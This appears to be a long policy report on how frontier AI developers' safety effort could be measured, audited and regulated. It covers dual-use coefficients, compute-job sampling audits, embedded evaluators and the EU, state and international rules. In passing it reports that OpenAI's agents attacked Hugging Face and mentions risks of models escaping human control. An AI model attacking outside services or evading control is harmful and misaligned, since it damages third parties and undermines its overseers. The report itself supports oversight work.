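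Dividing spending by recorded staff time would appeal to companies that already track engineers' hours, and to auditors, who could compare the records with calendars or code. It works badly when most of the cost is compute. Suppose dual-use spending consists of $800 million for compute and $200 million for staff, and safety work takes 20 percent of staff time but only 5 percent of compute. Applying the staff percentage to all the spending would count $200 million as safety. Applying each percentage to its own cost gives $80 million, and a safety share of 4.8 percent. Staff also learn which answers their managers want, and timesheets leave out work done by AI agents.

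A government with few inspectors might prefer a fixed coefficient, like the one the European Commission used for climate spending. Companies then can't argue for a higher percentage for a particular project, but they can relabel capabilities work as dual-use. Every $200 million they relabel adds a percentage point to the safety share. A company also gets no credit for making its dual-use projects more useful for safety. The 50 percent coefficient is arbitrary too. With the Commission's 40 percent, the invented company would report a safety share of 8 percent.

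Economists and foundations would care most about incremental cost, because it shows what the safety aim changed. The Frascati Manual applies the same idea to the extra cost of an experimental icebreaker. For safety training that weakened a model's reasoning, the incremental cost could include the compute needed to repair the damage. But nobody can observe what a company would have spent without the safety aim, so the company can exaggerate its safety effort by claiming that it would have spent very little.

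Informed people disagree about such counterfactuals. Paul Christiano, who helped develop preference training, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it mattered little to companies' profits at the time, partly because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A commenter guessed that preference training explained most of ChatGPT's commercial success. If Christiano was right, companies had little commercial reason to pay for it, and more of its cost was incremental. The incremental cost of a safeguard shrinks once customers expect it, because the company would then build it anyway.

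### Three lines instead of one

A company could avoid choosing a rule by reporting safety, dual-use work and capabilities as three separate amounts. Readers could then apply their own coefficient. If *S* is pure safety spending, *D* is dual-use spending, *T* is total R&D and *c* is the fraction of dual-use work they want to count, then:

safety share = (*S* + *c* × *D*) ÷ *T*

Suppose a rival with the same R&D budget spends more on pure safety research but less on dual-use work:

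| | Safety | Dual-use | Capabilities | Possible safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company | $400 million | $1,000 million | $8,600 million | 4–14% |
| Rival | $600 million | $200 million | $9,200 million | 6–8% |

The hypothetical company has a larger safety share than its rival only if readers count more than a quarter of dual-use work as safety. If a standard required only one figure, its rule for dividing dual-use work would determine which company ranked higher, and most readers would not know this.

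Reporting three lines would also make Anthropic's 6 percent easier to interpret. If Anthropic put the ties it now counts as capability on a separate line, readers could see whether they would add half a percentage point or ten points to its share.

The middle line would also help a regulator set policy, because in Gan's model the valuable information is whether safety compute also advances capabilities. It would show how much money went to dual-use work, but not how much each project advanced safety or capabilities.

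Developers could also use the middle line to hide capabilities work. A developer facing both a safety floor and a limit on capabilities research would want to count dual-use work towards the floor but not towards the limit. A regulator could prevent this by counting only the first line towards the floor and the other two towards the limit. That would remove the reason to move capabilities projects into the middle line, but developers would then try to pass dual-use projects off as pure safety.

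### Who decides borderline cases

Project leaders know their work best, but their budgets and reputations may depend on how it is labeled. Ren and colleagues describe another bias, "safety by association", in which people accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. A company that classified projects by team would introduce this bias into its reported safety effort.

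The Emerging Technology Observatory had a similar problem when it wanted to count safety papers. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that no widely accepted standard existed for what to include, so the team wrote a definition with subject experts. Staff used it to label articles, and the team revised it over several rounds. Developers could do the same with descriptions of real projects. Suppose two people separately sort 200 of the invented company's projects and disagree about 20, worth $10 million each. Up to $200 million, or 2 percentage points of the safety share, would then depend on who did the sorting. If the company also published that 2-point figure, readers would know that a one-point change could come from the sorting alone.

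Project leaders could propose a label before work starts, when they don't yet know whether the results will help the product. Staff outside the research teams could review the label, and an outside panel could decide the hardest cases using descriptions that omit commercial details. If the panel published its reasons, companies could apply them to later projects. Researchers from rival companies would have the expertise to serve on the panel and a reason to challenge labels that overstate safety work, though they might be lenient with each other if every company wanted to report a higher safety figure. Preference training would be a good first case because every frontier developer does some and companies could easily classify it differently.

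### Crude rules and accurate ones

Suppose a fifth of the invented company's dual-use work is for safety, so that its true safety share is 6 percent. The 50 percent coefficient gives 9 percent, which overstates the share by half. But the same coefficient applies every year, so readers can still see whether spending on each kind of work is rising. Under a rule that relied on judgement, a manager who needed a better figure could decide that the fraction was 35 percent. The reported share would then rise from 6 to 7.5 percent without any change in the research, and outsiders couldn't tell this from a real improvement.

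The coefficient has the opposite weakness. If the company cut the safety part of its dual-use work from a fifth to a tenth, its true safety share would fall to 5 percent, but it would still report 9 percent. An honest estimate of each project would reflect the change.

For a legal minimum, the crude rule is probably better, because a company just below the minimum has the most to gain from a generous judgement. Research funders need the more accurate estimate and can check a few large projects closely, which would be too expensive to do for every project every year. Companies could meet both needs by reporting the three lines and letting the regulator apply a fixed coefficient to the middle one. They would still have to assign each project to a line, but choosing between three lines leaves less room for manipulation than choosing any percentage from 0 to 100.

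## What it would take to verify a reported figure

Outsiders can trust a company's three lines only if someone independent has checked the records behind them. An auditor who does this gives assurance, a stated degree of confidence that the reported figure is right. Assurance is fairly easy to give about how many chips a company used and for how long, but much harder about what the work was for.

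### From company records to a published figure

Suppose a developer announces that 5 percent of its compute last quarter went to safety. The figure starts with researchers, who tag each job they submit to a computing cluster, for example with a project code. Scheduling software logs the tag, the number of chips and the running time. An analyst looks up each project's purpose in a ledger that managers keep, and adds up the chip time. Executives then choose which period and which total to publish.

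| Record | What an auditor can learn | Common errors | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and team lists | Who worked on which team, and at what cost | Part-time safety work in other teams is missing | Staff lists with roles and dates, and interviews |
| Project ledger | Each project's stated purpose and budget | Managers may rewrite a purpose once they know how the company will report it | Every dated version of each entry |
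| Job tags | Chip time for each project | Outdated tags, or one job that serves two projects | Scheduler logs, the code and the people who ran it |
| Cloud bills | Total chip time rented from other companies | Chips the company owns, or that a partner pays for, are missing | Invoices and contracts, ideally from the cloud provider |

Many tagging errors are accidental, such as when a researcher reuses last month's script and forgets to change the tag. But tags can also determine who gets chips. If safety teams aren't using all of their protected allowance, a capabilities researcher with a deadline has a reason to tag a job as safety. If the safety allowance is too small, as Kahn's sources said it was at OpenAI, safety researchers may use another team's allowance, and the company will then count their work as capabilities.

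Cloud bills are valuable because another company produces them. Suppose a developer reports a safety share of 5 percent because its logs cover 88 million chip-hours and 4.4 million of those have a safety tag. If the bills show 100 million chip-hours, the auditor has to ask about the other 12 million. The chips may have been idle during those hours. But if the hours went to training runs on a cluster that the logs don't cover, the safety share was 4.4 percent.

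Staff time is harder to check, because payroll records don't show what each engineer worked on. Companies could survey their staff, but the answers would be weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models. METR thought the cited results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. An auditor could compare survey answers with the project ledger and the code each person submitted.

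### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now leads a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper covers claims about safety and security practices, not resources, but it would give auditors access to records that include staff lists and compute allocation. The table applies the paper's four levels to a safety share.

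| Level | Relevant access | What the auditor could establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Organisation chart, list of key staff, written statements by the company | The company has a method and describes it consistently | Nearly everything about compute, which the auditor takes on trust |
| 2, moderate | Compute allocation records, samples of training and testing logs, interviews across teams | The jobs sampled support the figure, or don't | Jobs outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
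| 3, high | Detailed logs that the auditor can trace cryptographically to their source, over several years | The total includes every training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware, unannounced inspections | The total is right even if the company tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

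A level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and mostly covers a single AI system, so it is of little use for checking a safety share, which describes a whole company. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could test the figure, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible.

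Cost is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The invented company spends $240 million a year on compute for safety research, so a $1 million audit would cost about 0.4 percent of that spending.

### What can be proved about compute

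In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask whether governments could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They judge that nobody could verify rules about computing in data centres today, but that governments probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special verification hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted to process secret data.

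The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as military secrecy and training spread over many small sites. An auditor who has been given access by a company has an easier job. The report says compute is the best input to check because chips are physical objects, which makes it easier to put verifiable controls on them than on data or algorithms.

Even perfect verification of this kind would not show what a job was for. To find that out, an auditor has to read the project ledger, talk to the researchers and see what the company did with the result.

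### A worked audit

No auditor could read every job, so the practical method is to sample them. Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the developer's safety-tagged jobs, weighted by compute. A job that used 1,000 chip-hours is then ten times as likely to be drawn as one that used 100. Without weighting, tiny tests would fill the sample because there are thousands of them, and the auditor could easily miss one huge training run with the wrong tag.

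Reviewers read the code and the ledger entry for each job, question the researcher if the purpose is unclear, and accept 320 of the 400, or 80 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.04, or about 4 percentage points

Between 76 and 84 percent of the safety-tagged compute was probably for safety. Multiplying the reported 5 percent by 0.8 gives a confirmed share of about 4 percent of all compute, with a range of 3.8 to 4.2. Reviewing 1,600 jobs would halve the margin but would hardly be worth the work.

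The 4 percent estimate is incomplete, because a sample of safety-tagged jobs can only reveal overstatement. The other 95 percent of compute may include untagged safety work, such as the jobs that safety researchers ran on another team's allowance. If 1 percent of the untagged compute was for safety, it would add 0.95 points and bring the true share to almost 5 percent. The company's figure would then be about right, even though a fifth of the compute behind it was wrongly tagged.

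The auditor therefore needs a second sample, drawn from the untagged jobs. Its estimate will be much less precise, because a percentage point of the untagged compute is 19 times as large as a point of the tagged compute. Suppose the auditor reviews 400 untagged jobs, again weighted by compute, and finds that four were for safety. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.5 percent, which would put the company's total safety share between about 4.3 and 6.4 percent. Narrowing the second sample's margin to 0.2 percentage points of all compute would take about 8,600 jobs. Dividing the untagged jobs by team and sampling most heavily where safety work is likely would take less work.

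### Agreeing on the rules first

These margins cover only sampling error. Suppose that 300 of the 400 tagged jobs are clearly safety research, 60 clearly aren't, and 40 are training on human preferences. A reviewer who doesn't count preference training as safety research would accept 300 jobs and confirm a share of 3.75 percent, while one who does would accept 340 and confirm 4.25 percent. A larger sample would not shrink this gap, because it would contain about the same proportion of preference training.

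Reviewers should settle the category rules on a few practice jobs before they see any results. If they waited, they would know which rules would favour the company, and the company may be paying them.

An auditor could apply the company's own rule, such as Anthropic's practice of counting ties as capability, or a rule that all companies share. Without a common standard, only the first is possible. It would show whether the company had followed its own method, but the figure still wouldn't be comparable with a rival's.

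### Labelling jobs with software

An AI model could read every job's code and description and label its purpose, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on a sample. The closest evidence on how well this might work comes from the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Sorting jobs into three categories is simpler than reconstructing an attack, so an AI model may do better at it.

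Even a good labeller would give the wrong total, because safety jobs are rare. Suppose the true safety share is 5 percent and the software is right about 95 percent of compute, whether or not it is for safety. It correctly labels 4.75 points of the safety compute, but it also mislabels 5 percent of the other 95 points, which adds another 4.75. The company would then report 9.5 percent, nearly twice the truth. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct this:

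true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate) = (9.5% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 5%

The correction is sensitive to the estimated error rate, though. If the software mislabelled 6 percent of non-safety compute as safety but the auditor assumed 5 percent, the corrected share would be 6.1 percent. Researchers might also learn which words in a job description produce a safety label.

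Software would be more useful for choosing which untagged jobs people should read. In the worked audit, 1 percent of the untagged compute was for safety. The same software would flag about 5.9 percent of the untagged compute, and roughly a sixth of what it flagged would be safety work. Reviewers who read 400 flagged jobs would find about 64 safety jobs, compared with about four if they read 400 untagged jobs chosen at random. They would still need to read a small sample of the unflagged jobs to estimate how much safety work the software had missed.

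### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, are the obvious people to carry out such an audit. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them employee-level access, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. By late November the two companies had implemented their promises very differently.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, but compute is not listed as an exclusion. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish and says it is giving evaluators deep access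 instead. METR can therefore probably see resource data, though this does not guarantee access to every job log.

An earlier METR project suggests the same. From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access that included figures on training compute, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report on uncutnews.ch. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An Anthropic co-founder said this work was separate from that of the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

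Readers could not check much of that report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redaction would be less of a problem for a sampling audit, because METR could publish the category rules, the 80 percent figure and the margin of error without describing any project.

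Publication rights differ between Anthropic's evaluators, however. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and can publicly question redactions. Evaluators in the lowest of the three access tiers, which currently include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, would need approval to publish a finding that, for example, the safety share was 4 percent instead of 5. Independence is also a concern with Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has hired as an evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

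On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and talk to researchers. OpenAI's list, which may not be complete, doesn't mention compute allocation, budgets or staffing. The assessors' tasks also give them little reason to ask for such data. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality of its alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The 20 percent pledge is one of those commitments.

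The terms would also make a sampling audit difficult. Assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A reviewer who wanted to know why someone had run a job might have to ask the company first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can request more interviews, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months, and it may at least explain publicly what limited its work.

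Both companies grant this access voluntarily. Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Reports from insiders

Sampling would miss some problems. If a manager told a team to rewrite its ledger entries before the auditors came, the entries would look consistent, but the team would know they had been changed. Outsiders learned of the shortage of compute on OpenAI's Superalignment team from Kahn's anonymous sources, not from an audit. At their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would offer bounties to people who disclose compute that a company has left out of its accounts. A standard could also offer bounties to people who report deliberately false tags.

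An insider usually sees only part of a company, so auditors should use an insider's report to decide where to look. If an insider says one team mislabels its jobs, auditors can draw an extra sample from that team.

Staff also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an OpenAI engineer who noticed false tags would now have reason to keep quiet. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help, especially if the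 company didn't learn who had asked for one.

### Confidential reporting of industry totals

Companies that won't publish their own figures could report them privately to an independent body, which would publish only the total. There is a partial precedent in METR's first Frontier Risk Report. Four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR non-public information for it, including how they used their models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

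Suppose five developers report a combined $1.2 billion of compute for safety research. Each can subtract its own figure, but learns only the sum for the other four. If three of the five also publish their own figures, the remaining two can each work out what the other spent. Reporting only a combined total therefore protects companies' figures less as more of them choose to publish their own.

An industry total is no more reliable than the company figures that go into it. A company whose figure stays secret gains no publicity by inflating it, but has less reason to correct mistakes. The independent body would therefore need to sample jobs at each company, and could then report that it had confirmed, say, $960 million of a $1.2 billion total. A total would suit funders who want to know how much safety research the industry does. A regulator enforcing a safety floor would still need each company's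 figure, but could receive it in confidence.

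## What laws and codes require on safety resources

No law requires developers to add up their safety effort, either for the public or for an independent body that would publish only an industry total. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because companies that sign it promise "appropriate" resources for managing the most serious risks. California, New York and Illinois require published safety frameworks but no particular level of staff, budget or compute. The voluntary international commitments mention resources but don't give an amount.

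### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The Act leaves the method largely open, so in July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply.

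Outside experts drafted the safety chapter. In its eighth commitment, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, have signatories promise to give "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.2 makes the company's management bodies oversee this and lists what the resources will include:

- "human resources"
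- "financial resources"
- "access to information and knowledge"
- "computational resources"

The chapter's glossary, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the list a minimum, so a company that hired 50 risk staff but gave them no compute would fall short. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, but this definition specifies no amount.

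The measure is also a poor basis for counting safety effort because it attaches resources to people. The Code's example arrangement makes executives who run the core business, such as the head of research, responsible for managing systemic risk as well. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. If the invented company added up the resources of everyone with a risk responsibility, it would include the head of research's whole $10 billion budget. If it counted only the chief risk officer's team, it would leave out alignment researchers who report to the head of research.

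Samwald and colleagues are more specific about testing. Teams that evaluate a model must have "adequate compute budgets" for long, parallel and repeated runs, "adequate staffing", and enough engineering support to find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. They give a number only for time, saying that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The same conditions apply to independent outside evaluators. Another commitment requires resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents, in proportion to the incident's severity and the model's involvement.

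The chapter sets no minimum for safety spending, although Bengio, whose earlier paper proposed spending a third of R&D budgets on safety, chaired one of the working groups. The introductory principles recognise that managing systemic risk deserves "significant investment of time and resources", but they also give credit to a company that reaches equal or better safety more efficiently, which weighs against counting inputs. A signatory that cut the cost of its monitoring without missing more attacks could therefore claim to be following the Code.

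### Who signed and what the AI Office receives

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it has not promised the resources in Measure 8.2.

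Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They give the office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of approving it. By the time a model goes on the market, they normally also submit a Model Report on its risks and safeguards. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

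The framework has to describe who is responsible for systemic risk, but not how large their budgets are. The Model Report has to describe the access and other resources that evaluation teams received. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a report on safety effort, but it covers only the tests of one model. It leaves out, for example, a team studying why models deceive people, unless that team helped test the model.

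The AI Office can also ask for records. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management, and a board's approval of next year's safety budget would probably count as one. Outsiders are unlikely to see the budget, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

### What the Commission can enforce

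The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the AI Act, fines for providers of these models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

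The fine would be for breaching the Act, since the Code is voluntary. Samwald and colleagues write that even full adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory that severely underfunded its risk team would weaken its main argument that it was meeting the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the AI Office would still have to show a breach of that duty.

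The AI Office used these powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. In Mondaq's description, neither set concerned staff or budgets. But the Act lets the Commission demand any additional information it needs to check compliance, so it could probably ask how many people work on a risk.

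Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. A question about safety staff would also be difficult if it didn't define the term, because Anthropic could reasonably answer with either the people on its safety teams or the "hundreds" it mentions on its website.

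On 28 October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how companies should interpret this commitment. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities, which it treats as the part most in need of clarification. It analyses the resources measure in less depth and offers priorities for putting it into practice, but no checklist. This is understandable, since a regulator can check from an organisation chart whether a company has a chief risk officer, but has to judge how many staff are enough before it can check whether the officer has them.

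*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Incidents may be the most natural time to ask about resources. If a monitoring system raised an alert and nobody read it for two days, the AI Office could ask how many people were on call.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, was the first US state law on frontier AI safety and has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It requires each of them to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

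*California SB 53* (2025) addresses safety resources only indirectly. In its opening findings, the California Legislature writes that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it attaches no duty to this. The law uses a compute threshold to determine which companies it covers. It also includes a plan for a public computing cluster, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists alongside the law's reporting duties and whistleblower protections. Neither provision requires a company to set compute aside for safety.

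The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's finding about proportional care almost word for word. Like California's law, it requires published safety protocols but sets no requirement on safety resources. In March 2026 the state amended the act to bring it closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

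Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the other two states' laws, with some additions. The most important is an annual independent audit, which starts in January 2028 and has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

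The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, lists ten topics that a company's framework has to cover. The topic closest to staffing is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which a company could cover by describing a committee that meets four times a year. Large developers also have to file an annual disclosure statement with their names, addresses, owners and contact people, but they don't have to include anything about safety staff.

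Auditors check whether a company has complied with the framework rules, which contain no resource requirement. But they must assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people in charge. An auditor could ask to see the safety chief's budget, and could reasonably conclude that a chief without one isn't empowered. The company must then publish the audit report, though it may redact trade secrets.

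The Illinois bill also provides a possible basis for counting safety staff. To protect whistleblowers, it defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". A company can inform these employees of their rights by posting a notice or by writing to each of them every year and making sure they acknowledge it. A company that wrote to them would need a list of names, so it would know how many there were. The number would leave out much of what people mean by safety effort, since a researcher studying how models work inside might not be responsible for any incident risk. Still, the category is written into law, and a regulator could start by asking companies for the count.

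### When a company's own number becomes binding

Under the Illinois bill, a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, and California has the same rule. A figure that no law requires could therefore become enforceable if a company included it in its framework. If a developer's framework committed 20 percent of its compute to safety and an auditor found that it delivered 15 percent, the state attorney general could sue. If OpenAI had put its 2023 promise in such a framework, outsiders would have had a legal way to find out whether the company kept it, although the vague wording would still have made that difficult.

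The fines would be small compared with the possible savings. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, falling five percentage points short of its promise would free up about $500 million of compute in three months, while the maximum penalty for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. Damage to the company's reputation might matter more. A developer could also lower the promise openly, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The rule gives a cautious lawyer good reason to keep percentages out of the framework.

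Figures published elsewhere have weaker protection. Illinois would forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced a safety share of 14 percent, knowing it had logged 4 percent, might break this rule. But the invented company could reach 14 percent honestly by counting all of its dual-use work. Since no shared definition exists, it could argue that its method was reasonable, and a court would have little to compare that method with.

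A common standard could change this without a new law. Illinois lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, and the first is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". California's law uses the same words. If a recognised body issued a standard for reporting safety effort, a large developer's framework would have to describe how the company approached it. The company could choose not to use the standard, but it would have to explain why in public. The EU's Code similarly allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover the same topics.

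### Seoul, Hiroshima and the White House

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) places the EU's Code alongside two earlier international efforts, the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima Process. Both earlier efforts are voluntary and mention resources or investment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. To do this, they would develop governance frameworks and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". They would also "continually invest" in getting better at assessing and reducing risk. "Sufficient" sounds stronger than "appropriate" because it implies the resources are enough to do the job. But no organization judges whether they are, and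 the common elements METR found in company policies do not include staff or compute for safety research.

The G7 began the Hiroshima Process in 2023. One action in its code of conduct for AI developers is to prioritise safety research and invest in ways to reduce risk. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire that lets companies report how they follow the code, and about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered in the first round. In one of the questionnaire's seven sections, on research and investment, organisations describe how they advance work on topics such as safety, security, fairness and interpretability, and what they are doing about social and environmental risks.

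These are the right topics for a report on safety effort, but companies answer in prose. The invented company could describe its interpretability team, name two university partners and list some published tools, and its answer would read the same whether it spent $4 million or $400 million. The list of topics also combines fairness and security with research on misaligned models, so even a total would cover all three. Adding a few optional boxes for staff and compute would be a modest change to a form that companies already fill in, but nobody could compare the figures unless the form defined what to count.

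The newest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that it is not legally enforceable. The reported terms don't specify any amount of staff, money or compute. An auditor hired under the accord might consider resources when judging a company's controls, as an auditor in Illinois could.

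### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Duty on resources | Number required? | Public? | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute for managing systemic risk; "adequate" compute and staffing for model tests | No; 20 business days is a guide for tests | Summaries only | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act |
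| California SB 53 | None; published framework | No | Framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | None; published framework | No | Framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | None; published framework | No | Framework and redacted audit report | Independent auditor and state attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
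| Seoul commitments | "Sufficient resources" | No | In part, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets | Nobody | None |
| Hiroshima Process reporting | Describe research and investment | No | Yes | Nobody verifies the answers | None |
| White House accord | None reported | No | Unclear | External auditor | None |

None of the seven instruments defines safety effort or sets a figure for it. The strongest penalties apply to the Code, whose wording is vague. The Hiroshima questionnaire has the most relevant questions, but no penalty is attached to it.

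### Could anyone test whether resources are "appropriate"?

When a task is clearly defined, a regulator could judge whether a company gave it enough resources without any common measure. Suppose a signatory planned 40 test runs to see whether its new model could help someone make a pathogen. The team had nine business days instead of 20 and finished 25 runs before its compute ran out. The AI Office could conclude that the resources were inadequate without knowing what share of the company's chips went to safety or what counted as safety. It would need only the test plan, the logs and an interview with the team. The same approach would work for checking whether staff answer alerts on time.

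Research on unsolved problems has no test plan to compare staffing with, so no number of researchers is obviously enough. A regulator would naturally compare companies next, and the glossary's definitions would allow this. A company can meet the "appropriate" standard by following best practice, defined as the methods that providers accept as best at the time. But those definitions concern methods, so a company with a tenth of its rival's researchers could reply that it uses the same ones.

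Comparing amounts would raise all the problems of definition again, including how to count dual-use work. The AI Office could solve this for its own purposes by sending every signatory the same question with the same definitions, such as a request for FTEs and compute on three lines. According to the European Commission, the Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories set up to apply the Code consistently, and it could test the wording there first.

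Even then, a low figure would only be a reason to investigate. The measure requires resources appropriate to the risks of a company's models, so a developer with weaker models could justify a smaller team. The developer with the most capable models would find it harder to justify having the smallest team.

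## Who could maintain a common standard

Even if the AI Office sent every company the same question, someone would have to update the definitions as research changed and rule on cases that the definitions didn't foresee. A good keeper of the standard would pass five tests:

- independence: AI developers can't veto its decisions or cut its budget
- technical skill: its staff can read a project description and tell interpretability research from product work
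- access: it can see the job logs, project ledgers and staff lists behind a figure
- authority: it can make a company report
- speed: it can change a definition within months

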